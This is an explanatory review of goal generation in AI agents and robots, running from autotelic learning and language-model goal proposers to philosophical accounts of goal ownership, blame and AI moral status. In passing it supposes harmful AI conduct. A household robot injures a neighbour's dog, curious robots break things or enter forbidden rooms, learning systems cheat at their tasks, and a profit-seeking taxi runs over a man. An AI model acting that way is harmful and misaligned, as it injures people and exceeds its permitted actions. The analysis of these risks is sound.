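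Molineaux and colleagues found that each of ARTUE's components contributed to its performance. McKenney and Ruml reply that this doesn't prove the components are necessary, just as an engine stopping when you remove its carburettor doesn't prove that engines need carburettors, because fuel injection might work better. Their own agent, a ship that protects cargo ships from hidden submarines, has no separate machinery for goals and only tries to keep penalties low. The penalty is 1 for each move, 20 for damage to a cargo ship and 80 for the loss of one. Before each move, the agent generates 30 possible arrangements of submarines, predicts the results of each available action over the next few steps, and picks the action with the lowest average penalty. If moving two squares would prevent damage to a cargo ship, the trip is worthwhile once the chance of that damage exceeds 2 / 20, or 10 per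 cent.

In 200 randomly generated worlds, this ship had lower costs than ships that stayed still, moved at random, followed a fixed patrol, or patrolled and responded to attacks. It also began to patrol, although it had no rule for patrolling. McKenney and Ruml conclude that a capable planner makes separate goal reasoning unnecessary. But they didn't run ARTUE in their simulation, so their results show that a planner can manage without goal reasoning, but not that it does better than a system that uses it.

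If a goal has to be a represented outcome, this ship doesn't have the goal of patrolling. It represents submarines and costs, and its behavior looks like a patrol to an observer. It also puts everything on a single scale. Beaudoin and Sloman thought this was wrong for people, but a ship needn't have human preferences. In both programs, people decided what matters. ARTUE's programmers wrote rules about sinking ships, and McKenney and Ruml decided that losing a cargo ship is twice as bad as losing the ship that protects it.

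### Practising what is improving

ARTUE forms a goal when something goes wrong. An autotelic agent generates goals for itself in order to learn, and rewards itself for reaching them. This is a form of intrinsic motivation, or motivation by an activity itself without any outside reward. The basic algorithm is a loop:

1. Choose a goal from the set of possible goals, such as opening a drawer.
2. Attempt it.
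3. Score the attempt, for example 1 for success and 0 for failure.
4. Use the score to improve the skill.
5. Use the score to update the rule for choosing goals, then go back to the first step.

The rule for choosing goals matters because there are usually too many to practise them all. One common rule favours goals on which the agent is making learning progress. Ideally, the agent would choose the goal that further practice would improve most. It can't measure future improvement, so it uses recent improvement as a guide:

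$$LP(g) = C_{\text{now}}(g) - C_{\text{before}}(g)$$

Here $C(g)$ is the agent's success rate on goal $g$. Suppose a robot has three goals:

| Goal | Success rate before | Success rate now | Learning progress | Chance of practising it next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| stack two blocks | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 | 7% |
| open a drawer | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 87% |
| thread a needle | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7% |

The last column uses the rule from late in training in *MAGELLAN* (Gaven, Carta and colleagues, 2025), when the agent makes 80 per cent of its choices in proportion to progress and 20 per cent at random. The robot mostly practises opening the drawer, because it has already mastered stacking blocks and is making no progress with the needle. A rule that favoured goals of medium difficulty would also pick the drawer, but it would keep picking coin-toss prediction too, because the success rate there stays at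 0.5 however much the robot practises.

Until the robot first threads a needle, the rule treats that task the same as an impossible one. The robot can discover that the task is possible only through its random choices.

Practising one skill can also make an agent worse at another. If the robot's success rate at stacking blocks fell from 0.95 to 0.70, its learning progress would be −0.25, and a rule that favoured only improvement would give stacking no priority. Gaven and colleagues therefore use the absolute value, so a loss of 0.25 counts as much as a gain of 0.25. The robot would then divide most of its practice equally between the blocks and the drawer.

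To use this rule, the agent has to know its success rate on every goal. Testing every goal regularly is accurate but takes too long when there are many goals. Updating a goal's rate only when the agent practises that goal takes little computation, but misses how practising one goal affects success on others. Experts can group similar goals, but the groups may be wrong. MAGELLAN instead trains a language model to predict the agent's success from a written description of the goal. When the prediction for one goal changes, the predictions for goals with similar meanings change too.

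Gaven and colleagues tested this in Little-Zoo, a text-only world. They report that only the agent using MAGELLAN mastered all the goals without extensive help from experts, and that it adapted faster when they introduced new goals. But they built Little-Zoo around hidden families of related goals, the structure MAGELLAN exploits, so it may do less well where goals with similar descriptions require very different skills.

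Some evidence suggests that people choose in a similar way. Gaven and colleagues cite experiments in which people who were free to explore various activities monitored their own learning progress and used it to decide what to do. They also cite work in which physical robots used related methods to learn skills such as tool use in a few dozen hours.

Learning progress explains why an agent might take up a goal as practice, but not why it would want the outcome. A robot that tidied a room because it was getting better at tidying would stop once it could do it well, whereas a student who wants to become a doctor doesn't give up medicine once she is competent.

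### Goals extracted from a reward

The loop also needs a set of goals to choose from. Rolf and Asada, who proved that any reward function can be expressed in terms of goals, also developed latent goal analysis, a method for finding those goals. The program first learns to predict the reward from the situation and the action, then uses a standard matrix technique to find the few combinations of features that matter most to the reward. These combinations form a small space in which the situation determines a goal and the action determines an outcome, so the program can compare the two.

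The program's first test was choosing news stories for visitors to Yahoo's front page, with a click as the reward. The data covered 1.6 million page views, 49 stories and 116 facts about each visitor. With goals in a space of five dimensions, the program did at least 2.25 times as well as random choice, while a standard method with eight dimensions did about 2.15 times as well. But even without goals, the program did 2.06 times as well as random choice, because some stories are more popular than others. Adding goals improved its results by roughly a tenth.

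The second experiment is more relevant to where goals come from, because the reward didn't describe a task. A simulated arm with three joints shared a scene with an object, and the reward measured how much there was to look at in one region of the image. The reward was highest when the hand and the object were close together, since both then fitted into the same view. The program learned to represent the object's position as its goal and the hand's position as the outcome of its action, and used these to practise reaching. At first some part of the arm touched the object, and soon the hand touched it every time.

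So a general reward for interesting views can produce the specific goal of reaching for an object. But Rolf and Asada chose that reward, fixed the number of dimensions at two, and gave the program the coordinates of the object and the hand. The program had to work out which of its inputs were relevant. That is much easier than discovering that the world contains objects and hands.

In *What if*, Rolf and Crook propose a way for an agent to generate goals outside its experience. They point out that existing planning programs already create new subgoals, but only to achieve a goal that somebody gave them. A household robot that had learned what its owner likes could instead predict the value of situations it had never encountered. If it predicted that a cake would make its owner happy, it could decide to bake one.

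The same reasoning could lead the robot to notice that the neighbours' barking dog annoys its owner, and to injure the dog to silence it. Rolf and Crook suggest giving robots a need for social acceptance so that they learn what people will tolerate. They accept that such robots might then share people's moral failings, and they don't argue that anyone should build them. A basic difficulty is that the robot's new goals would come from unfamiliar situations, where its predictions are least reliable. The cake would also be only a subgoal, because the robot would value it as a way to please its owner.

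### The GOAL-Robots project

GOAL-Robots, a European project that began in 2016, tried to combine curiosity with stored goals. Robohub describes a plan in which a robot would explore, discover interesting events that its own actions caused, and turn them into goals to practise. One simulated robot investigated spheres that could light up when it touched them. A lit sphere could become a goal, and the robot could later combine the skill of lighting it with other skills to reach more complex goals.

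The project planned a demonstration every year with robots such as the humanoid iCub. In the final one, a robot would look at objects arranged in containers and on shelves, then put them back after a person had mixed them up. This is a good test of whether curiosity produces useful skills, because the person chooses the arrangement after the robot has learned on its own.

Robohub published this plan at the start of the project, so it describes only what the robots were supposed to learn. Gianluca Baldassarre, who coordinated the project, later wrote with Duro and other colleagues in *Purpose for Open-Ended Learning Robots* (2024) that most robots of this kind have trained in simplified laboratories with few things to learn. A robot trained there is likely to acquire the skills that a user later asks for, but a robot in a real home is much less likely to do so.

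### Language models that propose goals

Language models can also generate goals, because they can describe a new one in a sentence. Voyager, a program from 2023, uses the language model GPT-4 to play Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and make things from them. GPT-4 proposes a task based on the current state of the game. *VoyagerVision* (2025) explains that one component then writes JavaScript code to carry out the task, and another checks whether it worked and gives feedback for the next attempt. Voyager saves successful code in a library of skills and reuses it in harder tasks. A survey, *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), reports that Voyager advanced through the game's technologies 15.3 times faster than the programs its developers compared it with.

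This speed depends partly on GPT-4's training data. *Lomekwi* (2026) gives the example of obtaining rotten flesh, which players usually get by defeating zombies. An agent has to see a zombie and recognize that zombies drop rotten flesh. GPT-4 had basic knowledge of Minecraft from its training, but an agent in an unfamiliar world would have to discover such facts. *Lomekwi* also presents evidence that more capable models do worse at this kind of recognition, so progress in games covered by the training data may not carry over to new ones.

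Later systems have kept much of Voyager's design. VoyagerVision adds images so that the agent can attempt building tasks, which are hard to judge from text alone. *Off-the-Shelf Autonomous Agents for Game Playtesting* (2026) reports that execution feedback, code generation and skill management are now standard in coding-agent software. Its own agent uses them to test games under the developers' direction, so Voyager's methods for carrying out goals can be useful even when people choose the goals.

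CAFE, a system for household robots, leaves more of the choice to the machine. As Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *CAFE*, describe it, the robot gets no instructions about a particular room, only three general categories of work: cleaning, safety, and storage or organization. It explores and records what it sees, then language models formulate tasks in four stages:

1. The first waits until there are at least four possible tasks or 20 new objects.
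2. The second proposes goals, such as washing a dirty bowl.
3. The third fills in the details, such as which sink to use and when to turn on the tap.
4. The fourth checks that the plan makes sense, for example that the robot opens the fridge before putting the potatoes in.

Chen and colleagues tested CAFE in 12 simulated rooms. On the most complex tasks, they compared it with a single language model that planned everything at once and with an adapted version of an earlier system, ProgPrompt. All three used the same underlying model.

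| System | Expected goals that it found | Planned actions that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| CAFE | 92% | 86% |
| Single planner | 74% | 60% |
| Adapted ProgPrompt | 80% | 58% |

Proposing goals was easier than working out how to reach them. Without the third stage, CAFE still found 91 per cent of the expected goals, but included only 19 per cent of the necessary steps, compared with 89 per cent for the full system. CAFE also did better when it formulated tasks less often. The full system did so about three times per run, while a version that did so six or seven times found only 72 per cent of the expected goals. Chen and colleagues also had a real robot demonstrate storage, cleaning and recovery from a failed grasp.

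These scores measure how well the robot's goals match a list the researchers prepared for each task. A robot that noticed a problem missing from the list would get no credit for it. The results are therefore good evidence that a machine can recognize what people would want done in a room, but they provide little evidence about whether it can come up with a worthwhile goal that nobody expected.

### What the designer still chooses

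Language weakens one of the main objections to earlier autotelic agents, that somebody has to specify the set of possible goals. MAGELLAN learns which goals to practise, but chooses them from a set that its designers supply. A system like Voyager can propose any goal it can put into words, provided the game allows it. *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (2025) concedes that no agent is open-ended in an absolute sense, because an agent's implementation limits what it can do, even if its behaviour looks unlimited and it appears to choose its own goals.

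Designers also choose why the agent should generate goals at all. A robot values learning progress because its rule for choosing goals rewards it, and Voyager looks for interesting tasks because its developers built it to do so. People don't choose to be curious, so having a drive they didn't choose doesn't by itself separate machines from people. Whether the resulting goals can still belong to the machine is a separate question. The drive also affects which goals a machine forms, and a drive to learn can produce many that are useful to no one.

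### Skills nobody needs

A curious robot in a kitchen might keep dropping plates because each one makes a slightly different sound when it hits the floor. Baldassarre and colleagues warn that robots can keep pursuing any experience that their programs treat as interesting, and may break fragile objects, search through someone's bag or enter a forbidden room. Even a harmless robot could spend months learning skills that its owner never wants.

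One way to measure the usefulness of a robot's exploration is to divide its life into two phases. In the first it explores freely, and in the second it carries out tasks drawn at random from everything a user might request. The measure is its average score on those tasks. In a small laboratory, a robot can prepare for most of the possible tasks. A house has too many for that, so the robot needs some indication of which ones matter.

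Baldassarre and colleagues propose to supply this through what they call purposes. A purpose is something a designer or user wants from the robot, such as having fruit sorted into different containers. The robot stores its own version of the purpose, called a desire, in a form that doesn't depend on a particular place. In each new place, it finds specific goals that satisfy the desire. In one kitchen it might put apples in a basket and pears in a bowl, and in another it might put bananas in a yellow box.

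There are two main kinds of desire. A need is one that the designer builds in, such as keeping the battery charged or collecting images of fruit to learn from. A mission is one that the robot learns, usually from a user. If $m$ is a situation as the robot represents it and $f(m)$ is the same situation as the user represents it, then the mission takes its value directly from the user's purpose:

$$U_{\text{robot}}(m) = U_{\text{user}}(f(m))$$

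If the user gives a basket of three apples a value of 1, the robot should too. Baldassarre and colleagues identify matching the user's values as one of the main unsolved problems. A robot that mistook tennis balls for fruit would value a basket of tennis balls just as highly, and would explore and practise accordingly.

The robot also has to decide which desire to follow at any moment. Some desires can take absolute priority, so that the robot never hurts anyone in order to finish the cleaning. Others can have weights that change with the situation, such as a higher weight for safety when children are present. Baldassarre and colleagues recommend changing these priorities and leaving the values within each desire unchanged.

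The framework deliberately returns the choice of the most important goals to designers and users, because it is meant to make curious robots useful. Baldassarre and colleagues acknowledge that even a built-in need is "a purpose of the designer that was hardwired in the robot". The robot keeps considerable freedom over the means. It can decide which containers to use, what to practise and, in principle, which new missions to create. But these missions are subgoals, because the robot creates them to help satisfy needs or missions it already has.

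In an example in the paper, a new robot starts with a need for company, a need for energy and an empty mission, in which every situation has a value of zero. It visits people during the day and recharges when its battery is low. It has no other desires until its user gives it one.

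## What makes a goal the agent's own

People, like robots, often get their desires from others. Philosophers have proposed several conditions for calling such a desire the agent's own, and three cases help to test them:

- The student's mother, who is a doctor, raised her to become one. She gave her a toy stethoscope, praised her science marks and talked about patients at dinner.
- Ben wanted to sail round the world until last night. While he slept, a neuroscientist secretly removed that wish and implanted a strong desire to be a doctor.
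- Engineers trained a hospital robot by rewarding it when patients recovered. It now pursues their recovery even on wards it has never seen.

Suppose two agents pursue the same goal, but only one holds it as its own. If both would drop a treatment on learning that it harmed patients, a devaluation test can't distinguish them, so ownership must depend on something other than whether the goal guides behaviour.

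### Producing a goal oneself

One possible condition is that the agent produced the goal. *A Perspective on Lifelong Open-Ended Learning Autonomy for Robotics through Cognitive Architectures* grades robots partly by where their goals come from. At the lowest level, where the hospital robot belongs, the designer sets a single goal. Robots at higher levels choose among the designer's goals or generate subgoals, and above those levels, the goals are unknown in advance.

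But the student and Ben didn't produce their goals either. If the condition rules out any outside source, hardly any human goal meets it. A reader's comment on Decoherency's *Three rules for any article on AI* (2018) points out that humans didn't choose to feel hunger, just as a heat-seeking missile didn't choose to seek heat. If the condition only requires the agent to derive the goal from goals it already has, the robot meets it whenever it forms a subgoal such as fetching a nurse.

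A reader of the blog Conscious Entities answers the comparison with evolution by distinguishing evolution's reasons from people's own. People evolved to enjoy sex because it leads to reproduction, but they want it because they enjoy it, and contraception lets them have it without reproducing. So an agent can satisfy a built-in drive while defeating the purpose that explains it. But this doesn't set people apart from machines, because learning systems, as the blog notes, often find ways to cheat at the tasks people set them.

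### Approving of one's own desires

Harry Frankfurt's 1971 account focuses on the agent's attitude toward a desire. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that only persons reflect on and care about their motives, which usually leads them to form second-order desires, or desires about their desires. A person identifies with a desire when she wants to have it and wants it to move her to act. In Frankfurt's best-known example, an addict craves a drug but wants not to act on the craving. If he gives in, he acts on a desire he doesn't identify with.

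On this account, the student's goal is her own if she wants it to guide her life, even though her mother started it. It isn't her own if she experiences it as her mother's nagging and wants to be rid of it. Ben might reject his new desire when he wakes up, but if the neuroscientist also implanted approval of the desire, Ben would pass the test. Frankfurt accepted this consequence because he thought it didn't matter how a person comes to identify with a desire.

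An engineer could give the robot a second program that examines the robot's motives and strengthens the ones it approves of. So this version of making a goal one's own, the last operation in the barrier argument, is fairly easy to specify. But the trainers could reward the robot for approving of its goal as easily as they rewarded it for pursuing the goal.

Gary Watson objected in 1975 that a second-order desire is just another desire. If the student's wish to treat patients needs her approval to count as her own, it is unclear why the approval doesn't need approval too. David Velleman looked for a motive that an agent can't disown, and proposed the desire to act in accordance with reasons. That desire is hard to disown because someone who wondered whether to reject it would already be looking for reasons. Alfred Mele thinks the search is misguided, because agents deliberate and decide, and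 no desire can do that for them. On his view, a person who acts on a motive she disowns still takes part in the action, though defectively.

Bratman, whose planning theory explains how intentions organize a life, appeals instead to self-governing policies, which are commitments to treat some desires as reasons and not others. The student might have a policy of giving weight to patients' needs when she plans her career, and none to her mother's disappointment. Bratman thinks such policies can represent her own standpoint because they help organize her life over time. This answers Watson better than adding another level of desire would, because a policy's authority comes from that organizing role. It also suggests that Ben's desire could become his own once he had organized ten years of his life around it. That seems right for people who grow into a life they didn't choose, but it would also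 mean that a manipulator could make a desire someone's own by implanting the policies that support it.

### Manipulation

Mele argues that a person's present attitudes aren't enough to determine whether a goal is their own. In *Autonomous Agents* (1995), he imagines two philosophers. Ann works extremely hard because she values philosophy above almost everything else. Beth is just as able but has other interests, so her dean hires brainwashers to copy Ann's values into her overnight and erase her competing values. Beth wakes up devoted to her work and, when she reflects on her new values, approves of them.

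Ann and Beth now have the same values and the same attitudes towards those values, but Mele judges that only Ann holds them autonomously. The difference must therefore lie in their histories. The brainwashers bypassed Beth's capacities for controlling her own mental life and left her with values that she can't in practice shed.

The neuroscientist did much the same to Ben. But the student's mother gave her daughter reasons and let her see what the work was like, and the student could have rebelled at sixteen. A four-year-old, however, has few capacities to bypass, so a historical account needs some way to tell education from indoctrination. One possible test is whether the upbringing also gave the child the ability to question what she had learned. By that test, a mother who made it impossible for her daughter ever to doubt medicine would resemble the neuroscientist, even if the process took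 eighteen years.

Mele's condition rules out certain histories without requiring any particular one. Before training, the hospital robot had no values and no means of assessing them, so the trainers bypassed nothing. If they later overwrote the values of a mature robot that could assess its own goals, its case would look much more like Beth's. A stricter condition, requiring an agent to evaluate every goal with abilities it already has, would bring back the regress of goals, because no child could do this for her first goals.

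A follower of Frankfurt can reply that the brainwashers wronged the earlier Beth by destroying what she cared about. This would explain why the story is disturbing even if the new values are now hers.

### Wants and logic

Another group of accounts holds that a goal is an agent's own only if something is at stake for the agent. Daniel McShea, the Duke University biologist who wrote *Machine wanting*, asks what it takes for anything to matter to an agent at all. His argument has three steps:

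1. Wants, preferences and cares are physical things or events, not propositions.
2. Logic leads only from propositions to other propositions.
3. Therefore no chain of logic can end in a want, and a machine that ran on pure logic would never want anything.

In *Teleology*, Duke University's McShea describes a purely logical being that meets a charging bear. The being can work out that the bear will knock it down and eat it, but it doesn't run, because those facts alone don't make it care. McShea takes the idea from David Hume, who held that reason can only serve the passions.

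McShea suggests that a want, in people, is a large and slowly changing field in the brain that directs the faster processes inside it. He compares it to the sound that surrounds a ship and guides a homing torpedo. If the torpedo drifts off course, the sound still surrounds it and steers it back. Someone who wants to post a letter may likewise stop to take a phone call and drive around a closed road, and still get to the post office.

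The argument about logic is convincing, but it excludes few real machines. The hospital robot got its goal through training, not by deducing it from facts. Training changed physical states in its hardware, and those states now steer what it does. To exclude the robot, McShea would have to show that these states lack the right structure, and he admits that his account of wants as fields is speculative. He also allows that ordinary computers might simulate the structure, although he suspects that it works better when one physical thing really contains another, which might require new hardware. McShea and Babcock later questioned whether systems divide sharply into those that can prefer things and those that can't.

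McShea also holds that people can't choose their wants, so Ben's new desire is as real a want as the student's. The theory explains what it takes to want something, but doesn't distinguish Ben's own wants from those somebody imposed on him.

### Needs and feelings

In *The Margaret Boden Lecture 2018*, Boden, a philosopher of AI, argued that computers can't care. People care about things because they have needs, and they accept goals only in relation to those needs. Computers have no needs, so they have no real goals. Her essay *Robot says*, adapted from the lecture, compares AI systems with a character in a Henry James novella who discovers that nobody has ever really mattered to him.

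Decoherency quotes the essay's example of a man queuing for rye bread. He may be hungry, or he may want to impress a guest with cucumber sandwiches, test the bread for poison or paint it. Boden argues that human goals rest on many kinds of needs, from food to friendship and esteem. She also contrasts Garry Kasparov, who was devastated when he lost to a chess computer, with the Go program AlphaGo, which felt no satisfaction when it won. She wrote that a computer's goals "are empty of feeling" (The New York Times, *Margaret Boden, Philosopher of Artificial Intelligence, Dies at 88*, 2025).

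Boden's argument combines two conditions, having needs and feeling them, but the first can hold without the second. A plant needs water but presumably doesn't feel thirsty. The hospital robot needs electricity to keep working, and whether it feels anything is a separate question. Boden replies that only living organisms have needs in the relevant sense, because only they exist autonomously. Decoherency objects that she doesn't justify this assumption, although she accuses the AI researcher Steve Omohundro of begging the question when he assumes that AI systems can care.

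Boden also argues that some person's goals can always explain why a computer has its goals. But the neuroscientist's goals explain Ben's new desire equally well. Ben would still be miserable if medical schools rejected him, so if feeling makes a desire one's own, his desire became his own as soon as he woke up. A condition based on feeling separates people from unfeeling machines, but it can't explain what is wrong with manipulation.

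Conscious Entities raises a dilemma for anyone who says machines could never have feelings. If feelings help to cause behaviour, they are part of the natural world, and machines might in principle have them. If they don't, it is hard to see how they could motivate anyone. This is a good argument against ruling out feelings in all machines, but feelings might still depend on a particular kind of body. In *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, Seth argues that consciousness is more likely a property of life than of computation. If he is right, Boden's conclusion probably holds for the hospital robot, and her two conditions go together after all.

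Some of the blog's readers define caring by what it does. One compares a robot vacuum cleaner's search for a power outlet to hunger, and another replies that a rock rolling downhill "wants" to reach the bottom in much the same sense. A third suggests that an agent cares only if it weighs its goals against one another. A digger wasp does badly on this test. After dragging prey to its nest, it goes in to inspect the nest. If an experimenter moves the prey a few inches, the wasp drags it back and inspects again, as often as the experimenter repeats this, while its young go unfed. The hospital robot could do better, but Boden would say that the test leaves out the feeling.

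A machine can cause trouble without caring about anything. In *Thinking intelligently about artificial intelligence* (2018), Boden says that robots won't want to take over, but might solve the problems people give them in ways that don't suit people. Computational Complexity's *Computers Don't Want* (2025) discusses a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that people can reason about advanced AI as though it had desires.

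### Keeping oneself going

Enactivists explain minds through the way living things maintain themselves while dealing with their surroundings. A bacterium has to keep rebuilding itself from the materials it takes in, or it dies. So sugar is good for the bacterium and poison is bad for it, whatever an observer thinks. The hospital robot stays intact whether or not its patients recover, so their deaths count as failures only by its trainers' standard.

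But people's goals often have little to do with survival, and a doctor who volunteers during an epidemic risks her life. Barandiaran and Rama's *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness* may account for such cases. It treats goals as temporary attractors, states towards which an agent's ongoing perception and movement tend to settle. Means-end relations link these goals to maintaining the agent's whole organization of perceiving and acting. On this account, the doctor may be keeping up the pattern of activity that makes up her life even while she risks her body.

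This wider idea of self-maintenance is also easier for a machine to satisfy. *From the logic of coordination to goal-directed reasoning* claims that an engineered system can have its own objectives without metabolism or evolution. The system must maintain its goals internally, evaluate itself, and revise its goals when necessary. An enactivist can answer that the system's hardware keeps running even if its objectives fail.

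Engineers could give a robot that cares for patients something to lose by making it find its own power and replace its own worn parts. That would give it a stake in finding power, but not in its patients, unless its power supply depended on their recovery. Even then, it would have reason to value their recovery only as a means of getting power.

*Desire homuncularism* sets a higher standard by requiring that complex desires be built from simpler ones. On this view, AlphaGo and perhaps today's language models have no "skin in the game" because their parts don't care about anything. A living cell, unlike a transistor, at least has to keep itself alive. But a whole often has properties that its parts lack, so the view needs a reason why caring should be an exception.

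### Agency in degrees

Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, avoids a single test. He measures agency on five dimensions:

| Dimension | What raises the score | What scores low |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | seeking certain states despite disturbances and, at a higher level, choosing actions by the value of their outcomes | a pocket calculator |
| Autonomy | acting without a prompt, and relying on learning more than on built-in knowledge | a chatbot that waits for a question |
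| Efficacy | affecting the world without someone else's help | a language model that can only produce text |
| Planning | learning that some outcomes are useful for reaching others, and planning further ahead | a chatbot that keeps nothing from one conversation to the next |
| Intentionality | having beliefs, and reflecting on one's reasons so as to endorse or reject them | a bacterium |

One system has more agency overall than another only if it scores at least as high on every dimension of agency and higher on at least one. A cat can affect its surroundings more directly than a person with locked-in syndrome, who can communicate only with her eyes, but the person is far better at planning and reflection, so neither has more agency overall. Dung treats a minimal degree of goal-directedness as necessary for the other dimensions, so a robot that moved entirely at random would not be an agent,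 however independent it was.

Dung treats two of the conditions for ownership as matters of degree. A highly autonomous system can develop goals that its designer didn't intend, and a highly intentional one can endorse its reasons. He deliberately leaves out stake, and his dimensions don't require consciousness, a living body or an evolutionary past, because an account that excluded machines from the start couldn't describe how they differ from one another. That is a good reason to use his scale to compare machines, but it won't persuade a follower of Boden that a machine's goals are its own.

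*Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere* argues from evolution that having goals is a matter of degree. It says that goals and preferences must have developed from very simple versions, and suggests that the simplest are circuits like the one in a thermostat. A gradual history makes a sharp boundary less likely, but it doesn't show that the simplest version has everything that matters about the later ones.

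Dung's scale is more informative than asking whether a machine is an agent, but it doesn't settle who owns a particular goal. Ben's main desire has changed since yesterday, but his five scores haven't, because he can still plan, learn and reflect just as well. A graded account of ownership would have to score each goal separately, perhaps by how far the agent has examined it and how easily she could give it up. Engineers could try to raise such scores one at a time without first agreeing on what ownership is.

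### Who is to blame

If a robot has no goals of its own, it seems natural to blame people for the harm it does. Harvey (2024) argues that developers have overwhelmingly built AI as tools without motivations of their own, so the blame for a robot takeover might fall only on human users. Boden also held users, manufacturers and retailers responsible.

Altehenger, Menges and Schulte (2024) argue in *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy* that an AI system can be open to one kind of blame. They imagine Tesber, a self-driving taxi whose main goal on the road is to maximize profit. It finds a man lying in a narrow lane at night, calculates that stopping would take time and that nobody will find out, and runs him over. A human driver who did this for the same reason would show ruthlessness. Altehenger and colleagues think people can fairly attribute a similar fault to Tesber, because its lack of any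 desire to avoid killing explains what it does, but they don't conclude that it deserves punishment.

Altehenger and colleagues' argument requires that Tesber can have desires, so they consider four theories of what a desire is. On the first, a desire is a disposition to do whatever the agent believes will bring something about. On the second, it is a state whose function, whether from evolution, learning or design, is to cause such actions. On the third, to desire something is to have a learning system that treats it as a reward. They argue that a machine could satisfy all three, and the hospital robot seems to. The fourth theory equates desires with dispositions to feel pleasure or displeasure. They leave open whether a machine could have desires in this sense, because nobody knows which physical or functional properties feelings depend on.

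On this account, the taxi Tesber can be blamed because it could easily have had a desire to avoid killing; its programmers could have installed one. A toddler or a dog couldn't easily have had so sophisticated a desire. Where a desire came from and whether the agent approves of it don't matter. But the ease of installing the desire seems at least as good a reason to blame the programmers. Altehenger and colleagues could accept this, because blaming the taxi doesn't excuse the people who built it.

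### Moral status

A being has moral status if it matters morally for its own sake. Dung reports that the dominant view is that moral status depends on sentience, the capacity for pleasant and unpleasant experiences. Most philosophers agree that sentience is enough but disagree more about whether it is necessary.

Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues argued in *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024) that there is a realistic possibility that some AI systems will deserve moral consideration in the near future. A system could qualify by being conscious or by having robust agency, the ability to pursue goals through something like its own beliefs, desires and intentions. They didn't claim that any existing system qualifies, or that agency without consciousness is certainly enough.

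Dung doesn't commit himself to the agency view either, but he explains how agency could ground interests. On this view, a system that seeks and avoids nothing has no interests. The ability to plan could give a system interests in the distant future, and perhaps an interest in not being destroyed, since one bad thing about death is that it frustrates long-term goals. But a system can pursue a goal without the result mattering to it in a morally relevant way. Reflective endorsement might make the result matter in that way, because an agent that examines its goals and decides to stand by them adopts a caring attitude towards them.

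Those who think feeling is necessary can reply that if the robot has no experiences, nobody is worse off when its patients die despite its efforts. The usual objection is that people can be harmed without feeling it, as when a woman's friends betray her and she never finds out. But she can feel, so her case may show only that unfelt events can harm beings who have feelings. The two sides disagree about whether frustrating a carefully considered goal is bad in itself or only when the goal belongs to someone who can feel. The student and Ben have interests on either view, so only the robot's moral status depends on the answer.

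## What robots and language-model agents do with goals today

In 2026, robots made beds and folded towels in homes they had never entered. Language-model agents, which are language models that use tools over many steps to carry out a task, completed software jobs that would take a skilled person two working days. These machines show which operations on goals a machine can already perform, and how reliably, but they don't settle what it takes to have a goal of one's own.

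### Who sets the task

In September 2026 the California company Figure published a test of Helix 2.5, the software that controls its humanoid robots. The robots went into 30 homes around San Francisco and had to tidy a living room, fold towels and put them away, or make a bed. According to Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes*, Figure had collected no data in these homes and did not adjust the software to any of them. The robots completed 56 per cent of the trials, while an otherwise comparable model without prior training on Figure's recordings of human behaviour completed 9 per cent. A trial counted as a success only if the robot finished the whole task, according to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*. The company reported these results itself, and nobody has yet reviewed them independently.

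Figure chose the three tasks and had trained the robots on them elsewhere, so only the homes were new. Other companies are widening the range of goals that a robot can accept. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) describes a model that follows unfamiliar commands by recombining skills from different tasks. The model got a robot to fold laundry, although the company had no laundry-folding data for that robot. X Square Robot, a Chinese company, let evaluators pick 312 tasks for physical robots and gave its model no demonstrations of them. Exame's *IA para robôs chineses acerta pouco mais da metade das tarefas inéditas* (2026) reports a success rate of 55.1 per cent, again the company's own figure, and warns against reading it as the chance that a robot would carry out any instruction in a home. Accepting more goals makes a robot more useful, but the robots did not form any of these goals themselves.

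The best-known measure of language-model agents is the time horizon, published by METR, an organization that tests what AI systems can do. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. In May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* put the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. METR said its current tasks can't reliably measure longer horizons.

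This figure describes how long the work would take a person, which may be very different from how long the model runs, and the model fails half the tasks of that length. Every task also comes with an instruction and a way to score the result, so a model could have a horizon of a thousand hours without ever adopting a goal that nobody gave it. A two-year-old adopts new goals all day but could not complete any software task. A long horizon is good evidence that a model can divide an assigned goal into subgoals and work through them, but it is no evidence that the model can form final goals.

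OpenAI described a similar division of labor in its own laboratory. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), it announced that its systems could, under human direction, do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, but that "people still set our research priorities". Chai and Railton, who updated their paper in July 2026, find the same division in most of today's AI agents, but they don't think agency has to work this way. Fixed responses take little thought and serve an agent well in situations that recur, but an agent that can change its final goals can adapt when its circumstances change.

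*From the logic of coordination to goal-directed reasoning* argues the opposite, that today's agents already evaluate and revise their own goals. The paper is theoretical, and the abilities it describes include breaking a problem into subtasks, criticizing one's own output and trying again. An agent that does these things revises its subgoals but still has the job its user gave it.

### From an instruction to a movement

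An instruction like "tidy the living room" doesn't specify how far a robot should bend its elbow, so most of the newest robots use a vision-language-action model to turn camera images and instructions into movement. Many divide the work between a planner and a controller.

*Grounding Hierarchical Vision-Language-Action Models Through Explicit Language-Action Alignment* (2026) describes a simple version. When someone tells a robot to clear the table, a planner, which is a model that handles images and language, breaks the task into shorter instructions such as "pick up the cup". A controller takes the short instruction, the original instruction, the camera image and the current state of the robot's hand, and produces the next eight steps of a movement. The controller is trained with correct short instructions from a dataset, but in use it receives whatever the planner produces, including kinds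 of mistakes that may not have appeared in training.

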